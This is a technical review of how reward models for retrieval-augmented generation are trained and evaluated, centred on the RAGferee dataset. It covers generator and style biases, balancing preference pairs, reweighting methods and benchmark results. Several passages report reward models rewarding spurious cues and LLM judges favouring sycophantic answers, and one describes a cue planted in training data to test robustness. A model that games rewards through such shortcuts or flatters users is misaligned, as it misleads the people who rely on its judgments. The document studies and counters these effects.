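*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models overrate particular language models. Five popular reward models scored answers from many language models to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval. The paper then compared each language model's average score with its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. The scores mostly rose with the ratings, but a few models scored much higher than their ratings justified. One of them, Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, sometimes outscored models with far better ratings.

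The Arena ratings also predict how often this Gemma model should beat GPT-4o-mini. The reward models' win rates differed from this prediction by 16% to 64% of the largest possible discrepancy. Zhu and colleagues corrected this by adding a constant to the Gemma model's scores, like the offset $b_m$, chosen so that the win rate matched the prediction. They then used the corrected scores to label answers to 20,000 prompts and trained the reward models further on these labels. The reward model with the largest discrepancy improved from 68.7% to 73.9% on the chat questions of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 68.9% after training on uncorrected labels. The one with the smallest discrepancy hardly changed.

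This is good evidence that reward models can overrate a particular generator and that correcting for it helps. It doesn't show that the reward models recognised the Gemma model or that uneven training pairs caused the overrating. The overrated models had all been through preference optimisation, so they may share a style that reward models score highly.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models trained on preference data from Tulu, a family of open language models, favoured Tulu's answers more than those trained on the Skywork preference data did. Uneven use of generator models could explain this, but so could other differences between the datasets.

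The same analysis found that reward models slightly favour answers from the language model they were built on, or from related models, regardless of their training data. Balancing the pairs is therefore unlikely to remove this preference. The preference could affect RAGferee's four reward models, which are built on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-Nemo and Mistral-Small, because all four of these language models also generated answers for the pairs.

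The DPO experiment by He et al. also varied the source of the answers directly, but it trained language models, not separate reward models. None of these studies trained one reward model on uneven pairs and another on balanced pairs from the same set of labelled answers, then compared them on answers from a single generator.

### Evidence about length, format and sycophancy

There is much more evidence about features that may accompany a generator. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote one answer to each of 100 queries to exaggerate the feature. It then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. The tests covered four reward models,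 all trained on the Skywork data, and three language models acting as judges.

Overall, the tested models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. A preference for lists is a fault only if readers don't share it. Readers did share it, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of the list pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

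Reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on 41% of individual pairs. Language-model judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. Labels from such judges could therefore introduce a bias towards flattery into the training pairs. This is less of a concern for RAGferee, whose queries are factual and rarely express an opinion that an answer could flatter.

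Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one answer had a list, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Across all five features, the average correlation was +0.36 with reward models' choices on the rewritten pairs and –0.12 with people's choices.

Such mild imbalances can lead to strong preferences because a ranking depends only on which score is higher. Taken alone, the figure for lists corresponds to a score offset of $\ln(0.655/0.345) \approx 0.64$, and the figure for jargon to 0.18. Differences in content will often outweigh offsets of this size, but if two answers have the same content, even 0.18 decides the ranking every time. One model's answers to the same query are often that similar, so a weak shortcut can matter more in use than in training.

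*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) tested how reward models rank two answers when the worse one has the more elaborate style. It trained a model with 4 billion parameters on HelpSteer3 using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The model ranked 91.3% of the easy pairs in RM-Bench correctly but only 41.3% of the hard pairs, which have this mismatch between style and quality. Guessing would get about 50%. A model twice the size scored 90.3% on the easy pairs and 49.8% on the hard ones. *DynaCF* also rewrote chosen answers with fixed rules that changed features such as formatting and wordiness but kept the main content. Several kinds of rewrite changed the score differences considerably, and some reversed the ranking.

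*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing reward models on votes from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred the answer with the less favoured style. The reward models agreed with people on 20% to 51% of these pairs, averaging 33%. Agreement would be higher on ordinary pairs, since the test includes only those where style and human preference conflict. Editing the linear layer that produces the score, so that it depended less on features such as length and confidence, raised the average by 18 percentage points without retraining the rest of the model. The model's internal state evidently contained useful information about quality, but the final layer had given too much weight to style.

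These feature studies show that reward models can learn the kinds of clue that would reveal which generator wrote an answer, and that they rely on those clues when ranking answers. None of the studies shows that a reward model has learned to recognise a generator.

### The same problem with query types

The type of query can't be a shortcut on its own, because it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels. A combination of query type and answer style doesn't cancel. Consider 200 pairs that each have one short and one long answer:

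| Query type | Short answer chosen | Long answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 90 | 10 |
| Multi-hop | 10 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Chosen and rejected answers can be balanced for length overall even when the rule "short for simple facts, long for multi-hop" picks the chosen answer in 90% of pairs. Balanced totals can also hide a shortcut based on which model generated each answer. If model A wins most of the pairs for health queries and model B wins most of those for sports queries, their total wins may be equal, but the generator model still predicts which answer was chosen within each domain. Developers therefore need to check the balance within query types as well as overall.

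Some of these patterns are legitimate, since a short answer is usually better for a simple question. The risk is greatest when one kind of answer always wins within a query type, because the pairs then contain no exceptions to teach a reward model when that preference should not apply. In RAGferee, a refusal wins every pair for an unanswerable query, so anything else those queries share, such as shorter contexts or a particular subject, could become a cue for preferring refusals.

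General reward models seem to have learned the opposite habit, preferring attempts to answer even when a refusal is right. Coman and colleagues tested four of them on ContextualJudgeBench, using pairs in which one answer attempts the question and the other refuses. The reward models correctly preferred the attempt in 79% to 93% of cases when the context contained the answer, but correctly preferred the refusal in only 8% to 31% when it didn't, below the 50% expected from guessing. Coman and colleagues suggest that general preference data has too few examples in which a refusal is right.

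The four RAGferee reward models trained without the context showed the same pattern, scoring 76% to 93% on answerable queries and 7% to 25% on unanswerable ones. This suggests that refusals were the rejected answer in their training pairs more often than the chosen one, since otherwise the models should have learned to prefer refusals. The evidence is indirect, because the benchmark's refusals are often several sentences long and quite unlike the single fixed sentence in RAGferee's prompt.

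## Balancing the pairs across models and query types

Coman and colleagues balance the generator models while they draw the pairs. Each model has one weight for being chosen and another for being rejected, and each time a model is selected for one of these roles, they multiply its weight for that role by 0.9. Their appendix describes this only in words, so the steps below fill the gaps with the simplest assumptions: every weight starts at 1, and the chance of drawing a pair depends on the product of its two weights.

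1. Group the queries by signature and start with the smallest stratum.
2. Draw a query at random and list the pairs that its labels allow.
3. For each pair, multiply the chosen weight of the model that wrote the chosen answer by the rejected weight of the model that wrote the rejected one.
4. Draw one pair with a probability proportional to this product.
5. Multiply the two weights just used by 0.9.
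6. Repeat with the reduced weights until the stratum has filled its quota, then go on to the next.

After a model has supplied ten chosen answers, its chosen weight is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. Suppose the next query has one failing answer and two passing ones, one from this model and one from a model that has not yet supplied a chosen answer. The first model's answer now has a 0.35/1.35, or 26%, chance of being chosen, instead of 50%. Its rejected weight hasn't changed, so its failing answers are still as likely to be selected as before.

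The ratio between two models' weights depends only on the difference between their selection counts. A model that is 7 selections ahead of another has about half the other's weight, and one that is 22 ahead has about a tenth. The discount therefore acts as a soft quota, which a lower factor makes stricter. Halving a weight would take 69 selections with a factor of 0.99, but only one with a factor of 0.5. Coman and colleagues report no results for factors other than the one they used.

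Weights affect a draw only when there is more than one answer to choose from. If 14 of the 15 answers to a query pass and one fails, the rejected answer has to be the one that failed, however low its model's weight.

### The second round over query types

The 50,000 queries were already stratified, but pairing changes the mix because queries with mostly good answers yield few pairs. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of simple queries, whose answers pass 95% of the time, and multi-hop queries, whose answers pass 60% of the time. A random draw from all possible pairs would be 83% multi-hop.

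The second round of sampling corrects this. The table compares the queries that went into pairing with the final pairs.

| Class | Share of 50,000 queries | Share of 5,000 pairs | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 32.3% | 24.7% | 1,234 |
| Comparison | 8.8% | 10.7% | 537 |
| Multi-hop | 5.7% | 8.1% | 405 |
| Evergreen | 52.3% | 45.5% | 2,273 |
| Fast-changing | 8.2% | 13.8% | 692 |
| Health | 6.0% | 5.0% | 250 |
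| News | 1.5% | 2.3% | 113 |
| Online communities | 0.7% | 1.2% | 58 |
| Unanswerable | 10% or 14.3% | 10.0% | 500 |

Coman and colleagues say this round was meant to restore the earlier balance, but the final pairs ended up more balanced than the 50,000 queries. Fast-changing queries, for example, make up a much larger share of the pairs than they did of those queries. The likely reason is that the sampler needed only a tenth as many items, so the rare strata ran out less often. The largest domain was about 200 times the size of the smallest in the original collection, 9 times in the 50,000 queries, and 4.4 times in the final pairs.

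### Auditing the published shares

If the 15 generator models contributed equally, each would supply 6.7% of the chosen answers and 6.7% of the rejected ones. The actual shares range from 6.1% to 7.3% of the chosen answers and from 5.6% to 8.7% of the rejected ones. The last column of the table gives the percentage of each model's answers in the dataset that are chosen answers.

| Generator model | Chosen | Rejected | Its answers that are chosen |
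|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.72% | 5.60% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.82% | 5.82% | 54.0% |
| Phi-4 | 6.42% | 5.56% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.62% | 5.78% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.10% | 6.22% | 53.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 6.50% | 5.76% | 53.0% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 6.44% | 5.72% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 6.80% | 6.10% | 52.7% |
| Reka Flash 3 | 6.56% | 6.28% | 51.1% |
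| InternLM3-8B | 7.32% | 7.08% | 50.8% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 6.64% | 6.80% | 49.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 6.54% | 7.76% | 45.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 6.88% | 8.54% | 44.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 6.50% | 8.28% | 44.0% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6.14% | 8.70% | 41.4% |

A generator-only baseline measures how much these differences give away. It is a predictor that sees only which model wrote an answer, without any of the text. If it sees one answer at a time, its best strategy is to guess "chosen" for every model whose chosen share is the larger one. With chosen share $c_m$ and rejected share $r_m$ for model $m$, it is right with a frequency of

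$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_m \max(c_m, r_m),$$

which comes to 53.7% for RAGferee. If it sees both authors of a pair, it can pick the model that is higher in the table. Assuming that the two authors are independent of each other, it is then right for about 55% of pairs. The published shares don't reveal which models met in which pairs, so the true figure could differ.

Some of this imbalance is due to chance. If a coin toss had decided the chosen answer in each of the 5,000 pairs, the shares would still differ a little, and the baseline for single answers would be about 51.5%. The remaining imbalance is real but small, and far weaker than the 86% in the earlier two-model example.

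The three OLMo models share a stronger cue, since together they supply 19.5% of the chosen answers and 25.5% of the rejected ones. If the models behind the two answers in a pair are independent, about 35% of pairs have exactly one OLMo answer, and preferring the other answer is right in 59% of those. A reward model could use this cue by detecting a style the three have in common, without telling them apart. The six models that descend from Qwen show the opposite pattern, with 40.6% of the chosen answers and 35.3% of the rejected ones. Giving each family its own pair of weights, in addition to the weights for single models, would have countered both tendencies.

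Gaps this large are odd given the discount. OLMo 2 32B wrote 435 rejected answers and Phi-4 wrote 278. With a lead of 157, OLMo's rejected weight would be less than a ten-millionth of Phi-4's, so the sampler would almost never have rejected OLMo's answer when Phi-4 had also failed the query. One explanation is that many queries had few failing answers for the sampler to choose from. That would fit the counts, which differ by up to 157 on the rejected side but only 59 on the chosen side. The second round of sampling may also have disturbed the balance between models, or the weights may have been reset in each stratum. Anyone reusing the method can avoid the shortage of failing answers by excluding queries with only one or two, where a failing label is also most likely to be wrong.

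### What has to be equal

To remove the cue, each model's chosen share must equal its rejected share, and even shares across models are one way to achieve this. A model could write 20% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones without creating a cue. In RAGferee, InternLM3-8B has the highest chosen share, but its rejected share is nearly as high, so knowing that it wrote an answer barely helps predict whether the answer was chosen. Qwen2.5-14B's chosen share is almost exactly what an even split would give, but it is the most favoured model because the sampler rarely rejected its answers. A developer who checked only the chosen shares would therefore mistake InternLM3-8B for the most favoured model.

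Even if every model is chosen in half of its pairs, knowing which two models wrote the answers can be enough to tell which answer was chosen. For example, suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, with the same number of pairs for each matchup. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can't exploit this pattern because it gives each answer one score, and no three scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. A judge trained to compare two answers side by side could exploit it.

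The shares also have to match within each type of query, and a single set of weights for the whole dataset may not achieve this, because the sampler starts with the rarest strata and corrects any imbalance in later strata, which contain different queries. Suppose model A wins 300 of the first 400 pairs, all multi-hop, because model B often fails on such queries. The weights then favour B in the next 1,200 pairs, all simple, and B wins 700 of them. Each model has now won 800 pairs, but the rule "prefer A for multi-hop queries and B for simple ones" is right in 1,000 of the 1,600 pairs (62.5%). Keeping separate weights for each broad type of query prevents this. Coman and colleagues publish the models' shares only for the whole dataset, so it is unknown whether RAGferee has this problem.

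### Discarding pairs or weighting them

Exact balance can discard most of the usable pairs. In the two-model example, 100 queries yield 56 pairs, of which A wins 48 and B wins 8. Keeping B's 8 wins and a random 8 of A's leaves 16 pairs and discards the other 71%. At that rate, a balanced set of 4,000 pairs would need 14,000 candidate pairs, which would take 25,000 queries. RAGferee had enough queries for this, but a company with a few thousand logged questions would not.

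With three or more models, a developer can save some pairs by balancing each model's total instead of every match-up. Suppose the candidate pairs look like this:

| Match-up | Won by the first model | Won by the second model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 40 | 5 |
| B against C | 40 | 5 |
| A against C | 60 | 10 |

Balancing each match-up separately keeps 10, 10 and 20 pairs, or 40 in total. Requiring only that each model win as often as it loses allows 50. In those 50 pairs, A beats B 15 times and loses 5, B beats C 15 times and loses 5, and C beats A 10 times. Finding the largest such set is a standard network-flow problem, in which each model is a node and each pair is an arrow from the loser to the winner. This sets an exact quota, whereas the discount only makes uneven use less likely. The disadvantage is that A's wins are now all over B and its losses mostly to C, so the reward model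 is trained on a rather skewed selection of A's answers.

Weighting keeps every pair. In the two-model example, each of A's 48 wins would count for one sixth in the loss and each of B's 8 wins would count in full, so both sides have a total weight of 8. Survey statisticians measure the cost of unequal weights with an effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is

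$$\frac{(48 \times \tfrac{1}{6} + 8)^2}{48 \times \tfrac{1}{36} + 8} \approx 27.$$

By this measure, the weighted set is equivalent to 27 equally weighted pairs, compared with 16 after discarding. But the 8 pairs in which the weaker model won carry half the total weight, and their labels are the most likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, only about 59% of such labels were right. Discarding has the same problem, because these 8 pairs make up half of the 16 that remain. If a second judge checks only some of the pairs, it should check these first.

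Weights may also lose their effect when a large model trains on the same pairs several times. The model can eventually rank every training pair correctly by a wide margin, and then every pair's gradient is small, whatever its weight. It therefore seems safer to discard pairs when they are plentiful and to use weighting only when the dataset is too small to discard any.

### Taking both answers from one generator

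Taking both answers in a pair from the same model removes the generator cue completely, because the offset cancels. RAGferee appears to have had each model answer each query once, in which case it couldn't form such pairs. A developer could instead assign each query to two of the 15 models at random and take seven answers from each, which needs slightly fewer answers than RAGferee's method. All 15 models would still appear in the dataset, but no pair would mix models. If a model passes 80% of the time and its answers are independent, 79% of its queries will have both a passing and a failing answer. At a pass rate of 95%, only 30% will. The real figures would be lower, because a model that gets a question right once tends to get it right again.

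The closest experiment used DPO to train language models rather than training reward models. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs in several ways for the same 10,000 safety-related prompts and used them to train six language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They then tested each trained model on 100 harmful prompts and counted how often GPT-4o gave its answer the worst harmfulness rating. The percentages below are averages over the six models.

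| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | The trained model's own | 54% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 22% |
| Best of the trained model's own | Worst of its own | 14% |

Pairs from a single model gave the lowest rate for all six models. Taking every chosen answer from one source and every rejected answer from another did far more harm than mixing the sources. To see why, Wang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It separated them almost perfectly when one side came from GPT-4o, while the single-model answers overlapped. The DPO loss on the GPT-4o pairs also fell to nearly zero within the first few steps, far too quickly for the model to have learned much about safety.

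Wang and colleagues then tried to find which feature revealed an answer's source. They used pairs in which the chosen answer came from the original dataset and the rejected one from the model in training. With these pairs, the model had given harmful answers to 51% of the prompts. Matching the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers lowered this rate to 49%, removing formatting marks raised it to 60%, and keeping only pairs with equally relevant answers gave 53%. With 100 prompts, differences of this size could easily be noise, but no change brought the rate far below 51%. If this carries over to reward models, balancing the source is safer than trying to list and remove every feature that reveals it.

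The experiment doesn't show that balanced pairs from many models are worse than pairs from one. The pool of 11 models was unbalanced, because an existing reward model picked the best and worst answers and presumably favoured the stronger models. DPO in particular should also work better with a model's own answers, because it directly changes how likely that model is to write them. On general benchmarks such as MMLU, all the ways of making pairs gave nearly the same results.

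The main objection to training a reward model only on single-generator pairs is that it may later have to rank answers from different models. A mixture seems sensible, with mostly single-generator pairs if the reward model will score one model's answers, as in reinforcement learning, and more balanced cross-model pairs if it will choose between models.

### Comparing only within strata

Pairing answers from the same generator is one way to compare only things that share a known source of distortion. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) applies the same idea to the strength of preferences. People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one answer, so response times indicate how far apart two scores should be. But some people are generally faster than others, so comparing times between people would confuse their usual speed with the strength of their preferences. ResponseRank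 therefore groups comparisons by annotator, or by another factor that affects response times, and ranks them from fastest to slowest only within each group.

The reward model learns from these rankings as well as from the preferences. Let $s_i$ be the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one in comparison $i$. Each ranking ends with an artificial entry whose value is fixed at 0, and the model gives the ranking a probability by picking the entries in order. For a fast comparison with $s_1 = 1.7$ and a slow one with $s_2 = 0.5$, this is

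$$\frac{e^{1.7}}{e^{1.7}+e^{0.5}+e^{0}} \times \frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+e^{0}} \approx 0.67 \times 0.62 \approx 0.42.$$

The first factor is larger when the fast comparison has the wider gap. The fixed entry pushes both differences above zero, so the chosen answers score higher than the rejected ones. When a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

On artificial data with simulated response times and groups that responded at different speeds, ResponseRank needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match a Bradley–Terry model. The advantage disappeared when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times, so it came from the times and not from the form of the loss.

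RAGferee's yes-or-no labels don't measure strength, but a developer could measure it by the number of unsupported sentences or the agreement among several judges. Either measure would probably vary with the type of query, because a long answer to a multi-hop question has more sentences that can fail. Ranking pairs only within a query type would prevent the reward model from treating this variation as a difference in quality. It would not remove the generator cue, because if A wrote most of the chosen answers in a group, scoring A's answers higher would still lower the loss.

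### Adding pairs that contradict the shortcut

Instead of removing pairs, a developer can add new ones in which the shortcut fails. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) does this with answers to other queries. It adds two chosen and two rejected answers from elsewhere in the dataset to each original pair, which makes six answers and 15 possible pairs, including the original. Eight of the new pairs match an answer to the query with an answer to a different query, and the on-topic answer is labelled as chosen. In the other six, neither answer is on topic, so the pair is labelled a tie.

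Features that don't depend on the query, such as length or a stock phrase, then appear on both sides. In the two-model example, A's 56 answers originally win 48 times and lose 8. Each answer also gains four wins in pairs where it is on topic and four losses in pairs where it isn't, for a total of 272 wins and 232 losses, a 54% win rate. The 54% figure overstates the protection because off-topic answers are easy to spot. Once the reward model ranks those pairs by a wide margin, their gradients shrink and the original 48 to 8 imbalance regains its influence. Liu, Xiong and colleagues dealt with part of this by keeping only the added pairs on which an already trained reward model's prediction was clearly off. Their final set had 2.4 million examples, built from 700,000 original pairs.

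On RewardBench, a general test for reward models, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy improved by 14 percentage points on hard chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. In another test, Liu and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" before 10% of the chosen answers in training. When choosing the best of several answers, the reward model trained with the added pairs was less likely to favour answers with this opening. Because Liu's team planted the cue, this is the most direct evidence that added pairs can weaken a shortcut without anyone identifying it in advance.

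Length may have accounted for much of the benefit. A language model trained with the improved reward model won 52.5% of length-corrected comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, up from 33.5%. ODIN, an older method that separates only the effect of length from the score, reached 48.3%.

The scheme needs changes before it can work for RAG. A fixed refusal sentence that was right for one unanswerable query is equally right for another, so it shouldn't lose for being off topic. RRM also treats rejected answers as acceptable for their own queries, but many of RAGferee's contain invented facts. Swapping the context would be more useful than swapping the answers. If passages about hotels replace the ferry timetable in the earlier example, the refusal should beat an answer that gives the crossing time. Neither answer's author or style changes, so only the context determines which is better.

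*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) separates an answer's features more explicitly. Its method, called Crome, assumes that the true reward depends on the query and on causal attributes of the answer, such as accuracy, and not on spurious ones, such as formatting. A language model writes altered versions of answers accordingly. Some change a causal attribute, so one version is better, and others change only spurious ones, so the label is a tie. For a tie with a score difference of $d$, a natural loss is

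$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is smallest when the two scores are equal. In the ferry example, changing 50 minutes to 40 would be a causal edit, and turning the answer into a list would be a spurious one.

Balanced pairs only make a bonus for lists useless on average, whereas a tie between a list and the same content in prose penalises the bonus directly. It is difficult to change the format without changing anything else. If a rewrite drops a qualification or a citation, the tie teaches the reward model that the omission doesn't matter. For RAG, the judge should label the rewritten answer again for factuality and eligibility before it enters the dataset.

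### Reweighting during training

*DynaCF* also uses rewritten answers, but only to set each original pair's weight in the loss. For each pair, Liu and colleagues prepare several versions of the chosen answer with plainer formatting, wording or tone. During training, the current reward model scores these versions, and the method measures how much each one changes the score difference between the chosen and rejected answers. If the original difference is 1.0 and two rewrites give 0.8 and 0.4, the average change is 0.4, so the pair's weight is 1 minus 0.4, or 0.6. A rewrite that reverses the ranking lowers the weight further, down to a minimum of 0.1.

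On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where style and quality conflict, this raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter reward model by 8.7 percentage points to 50.0%, which is no better than guessing. The larger model's accuracy rose by 4.6 points to 54.4%. Results on easy pairs hardly changed.

The results depended on when Liu and colleagues calculated the weights. When they calculated them once before training and kept them fixed, the smaller model scored only 38.5% on the hard pairs, worse than with no weights. Calculating them once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%, and more frequent updates gave steadily better results. The fixed weights came from a model that had not yet learned any preferences, so they poorly predicted which pairs would cause trouble later. This doesn't count against balancing generator models in advance, because the model that generated an answer stays the same throughout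 training.

DynaCF does not require a record of who wrote each answer, so it can be used on old datasets whose authors are unknown. It tests only chosen answers, and only for the kinds of surface change that its rules can make. Its extra scoring also slows training, especially when every input includes ten retrieved passages.

There is reason to be cautious about modified losses in general. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared reward models derived from the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on seven benchmarks. The original had the highest average score, and every variant with a modified loss scored lower, the closest by only 0.2 points. They limit this conclusion to that family of models, and their comparison did not include DynaCF.

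Their own improvement came from better data and the plain Bradley–Terry loss. Part of their method is an alternative to fixed quotas for query types. They test the current reward model on human-verified pairs, then add pairs similar to those it does badly on. They add eight pairs for each one it ranks wrongly, four for a pair with a preference probability of 0.6, and one for a pair at 0.9. Applied to RAG, this would add multi-hop pairs only if the reward model did badly on them, whereas equal quotas add them because they are rare. The method depends on the human labels, since a search guided by the judge's errors would collect more of the same errors.

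### Where balancing runs out

Even when pairs are balanced on recorded labels, each model's chosen and rejected answers can still differ greatly in other ways. Suppose every generator's chosen answers average 40 words and its rejected answers 70, because longer answers are more likely to contain an unsupported sentence. The generator-only baseline would score exactly 50%, but a reward model could still do well by preferring the shorter answer. The same applies to citations, lists and any other unrecorded feature. Taking both answers from one generator doesn't remove these differences. Length is easy to measure, so a developer can add it to the sampling.

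Each added characteristic also divides the pairs into smaller groups. RAGferee's 405 multi-hop pairs contain an average of 27 chosen and 27 rejected answers per model. The averages for online communities are below 4. Crossing the 15 models with all 30 domains and 7 levels of complexity would create 3,150 groups for 5,000 chosen answers.

Small groups are also hard to audit. If coin tosses had decided the chosen answer in every pair, a generator-only baseline fitted to the 405 multi-hop pairs would still appear right about 55% of the time, and one fitted to the 58 pairs about online communities would appear right about 64% of the time. The developer should therefore test the baseline on pairs it wasn't fitted to, where chance patterns won't hold. For a dataset of this size, it is reasonable to balance the models within three or four broad kinds of query, such as simple, multi-step, fast-changing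 and unanswerable, and to check only the totals for the 30 domains.

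## Training the reward model and testing what it learned

Coman and colleagues trained on 4,000 of the 5,000 pairs and kept 500 for development and 500 for testing. They made four reward models from Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters) and Mistral-Small (24 billion).

Updating every weight of a model this size takes a lot of memory. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small correction to it:

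$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}}\,BA.$$

The matrix $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. With $r$ and $\alpha$ both set to 16, the factor in front of the correction is 4. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, but its correction has only 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Coman and colleagues loaded the frozen weights in 4-bit precision. Training each reward model took four passes over the pairs and 3 to 8 GPU hours, with a peak learning rate of 0.0002.

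Anyone repeating this training would need to know how many GPUs each run used, which is not reported. The machine had eight GPUs, and each weight update combined 16 steps of one pair per GPU. A run on one GPU would have made 1,000 updates of 16 pairs each, while a run on all eight would have made about 125 updates of 128 pairs each. The same learning rate can behave quite differently in the two cases.

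### Two chance levels

The main test was ContextualJudgeBench, whose 2,000 pairs combine human annotations with answers altered by language models. It has eight subsets of about 250 pairs each. Two cover refusals, one for queries that the context can answer and one for queries that it can't. The other six cover faithfulness (whether the context supports the answer), completeness and conciseness, each for both question answering and summaries.

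A generative judge compares two answers and outputs which is better. It sees each pair in both orders and gets credit only if it is right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. A reward model scores each answer separately, so order doesn't matter and random guessing would score 50%.

The published accuracies of the two kinds of judge are therefore not directly comparable. Suppose a judge knows the right answer for a share $k$ of the pairs and guesses on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

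$$k + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-k) \quad\text{or}\quad k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k),$$

for a generative judge and a scoring model respectively. Solving for $k$ puts them on the same scale.

| Judge | Kind | Published accuracy | Pairs it knows | Equivalent for a scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGferee, 24B | Scoring | 75.2% | 50% | 75% |
| OpenAI o1 | Generative | 55.3% | 40% | 70% |
| SFRJudge, 70B | Generative | 51.4% | 35% | 68% |
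| RAGferee, 24B | Generative | 50.4% | 34% | 67% |
| Skywork, 27B | Scoring | 59.7% | 19% | 60% |

The Skywork model was the best earlier scoring model in the comparison, so RAGferee's 15.5-point lead over it is sound. After conversion, its lead over SFRJudge, the best of the 70-billion-parameter judges, falls from 24 points to about 8, and its lead over o1 falls from 20 points to about 5. The conversion is rough because it assumes that a judge's guesses in the two orders are independent. If o1 always guessed by position, its equivalent accuracy would be 78%, and if it always guessed by style, 55%.

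Coman and colleagues also trained the same four language models as generative judges and describe these judges as considerably less effective than the scoring models. The published gaps are 18 to 25 points, but only 3 to 8 on the common scale.

### Where the lead comes from

| Subset | Skywork, 27B | RAGferee, 24B | RAGferee, 24B, trained without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answerable | 88.8% | 92.4% | 76.0% |
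| Refusal, unanswerable | 23.2% | 81.6% | 11.2% |
| Faithfulness, questions | 76.8% | 87.2% | 72.8% |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 61.2% | 75.6% | 64.0% |
| Completeness, questions | 64.4% | 65.6% | 60.4% |
| Completeness, summaries | 69.7% | 65.3% | 67.7% |
| Conciseness, questions | 43.5% | 76.5% | 59.6% |
| Conciseness, summaries | 49.6% | 57.0% | 43.0% |
| All | 59.7% | 75.2% | 56.9% |

Unanswerable queries account for 7.3 points of the 15.5-point lead over the Skywork model, and conciseness in question answering accounts for another 4. The lead averages about 5 points on the other six subsets.

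The refusal results are the best evidence that RAGferee's reward models use the context. A reward model that always preferred refusals, or always preferred attempts, would average 50% over the two refusal subsets. The Skywork model averages 56% and RAGferee 87%. About 400 training pairs with unanswerable queries were enough for this result. The reward model must have learned more than the fixed refusal sentence, since refusals in the benchmark are worded differently. In one pair, the query is what mTOR stands for, and the context is a hormone study that never mentions it. One answer notes this but still gives the correct full name, and the other is a refusal. The 24-billion-parameter model correctly preferred the refusal, while the Skywork model preferred the attempt.

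The RAGferee models are weakest on completeness. On summaries, all four scored 63% to 67%, below the 70% to 73% of the four general models. The training pairs contain no summaries, and because the reference answers were short, the eligibility judge had little basis for failing an answer that left out detail.

Some of the benchmark's labels are also doubtful. One completeness query asks which war was taking place in *Wonder Woman*. The answer marked as better copies two sentences about the comic books from the context and never mentions the film. The other correctly places the film in World War I, although it muddles the setting of the comics. RAGferee ranked the first answer higher, matching the label, while Skywork ranked the second higher, as many readers would.

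Copying the passages is a safe way to pass a factuality check, and the chosen answer about Oprah Winfrey's schools was a word-for-word copy, so RAGferee's pairs may teach some preference for copied text. The preference is probably not very strong, since ContextualJudgeBench's conciseness pairs partly test for needless copying and RAGferee did well on the question-answering ones. A developer can test for it directly by comparing the reward model's scores for good answers with its scores for passages pasted from the same contexts.

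### How many pairs it took

Coman and colleagues also trained the four reward models on smaller samples. With 500 pairs, the models' average accuracy on ContextualJudgeBench was already higher than that of most general scoring models. With 1,000 pairs, it was higher than that of every earlier model in the comparison, and it peaked with 4,000 pairs.

The quick rise suggests that the reward models learned something fairly simple. A sample of 500 pairs would contain about 50 with unanswerable queries, and learning when to prefer a refusal accounts for much of the final lead. The curve plots only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the models learned about refusals before faithfulness. Its shaded band shows the spread among the four reward models, not among repeated runs with different samples.

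The peak was measured on the test benchmark, so if Coman and colleagues chose 4,000 pairs after seeing this curve, the headline result is slightly too high. The effect is probably small. For comparison, the 24-billion-parameter model's own accuracy is 75.2% in one table and 75.5% in another.

### What the run without context shows

Coman and colleagues conclude that the context is crucial, based on the 56.9% in the right-hand column of the subset table, but the pairs behind that result also lacked the factuality label.

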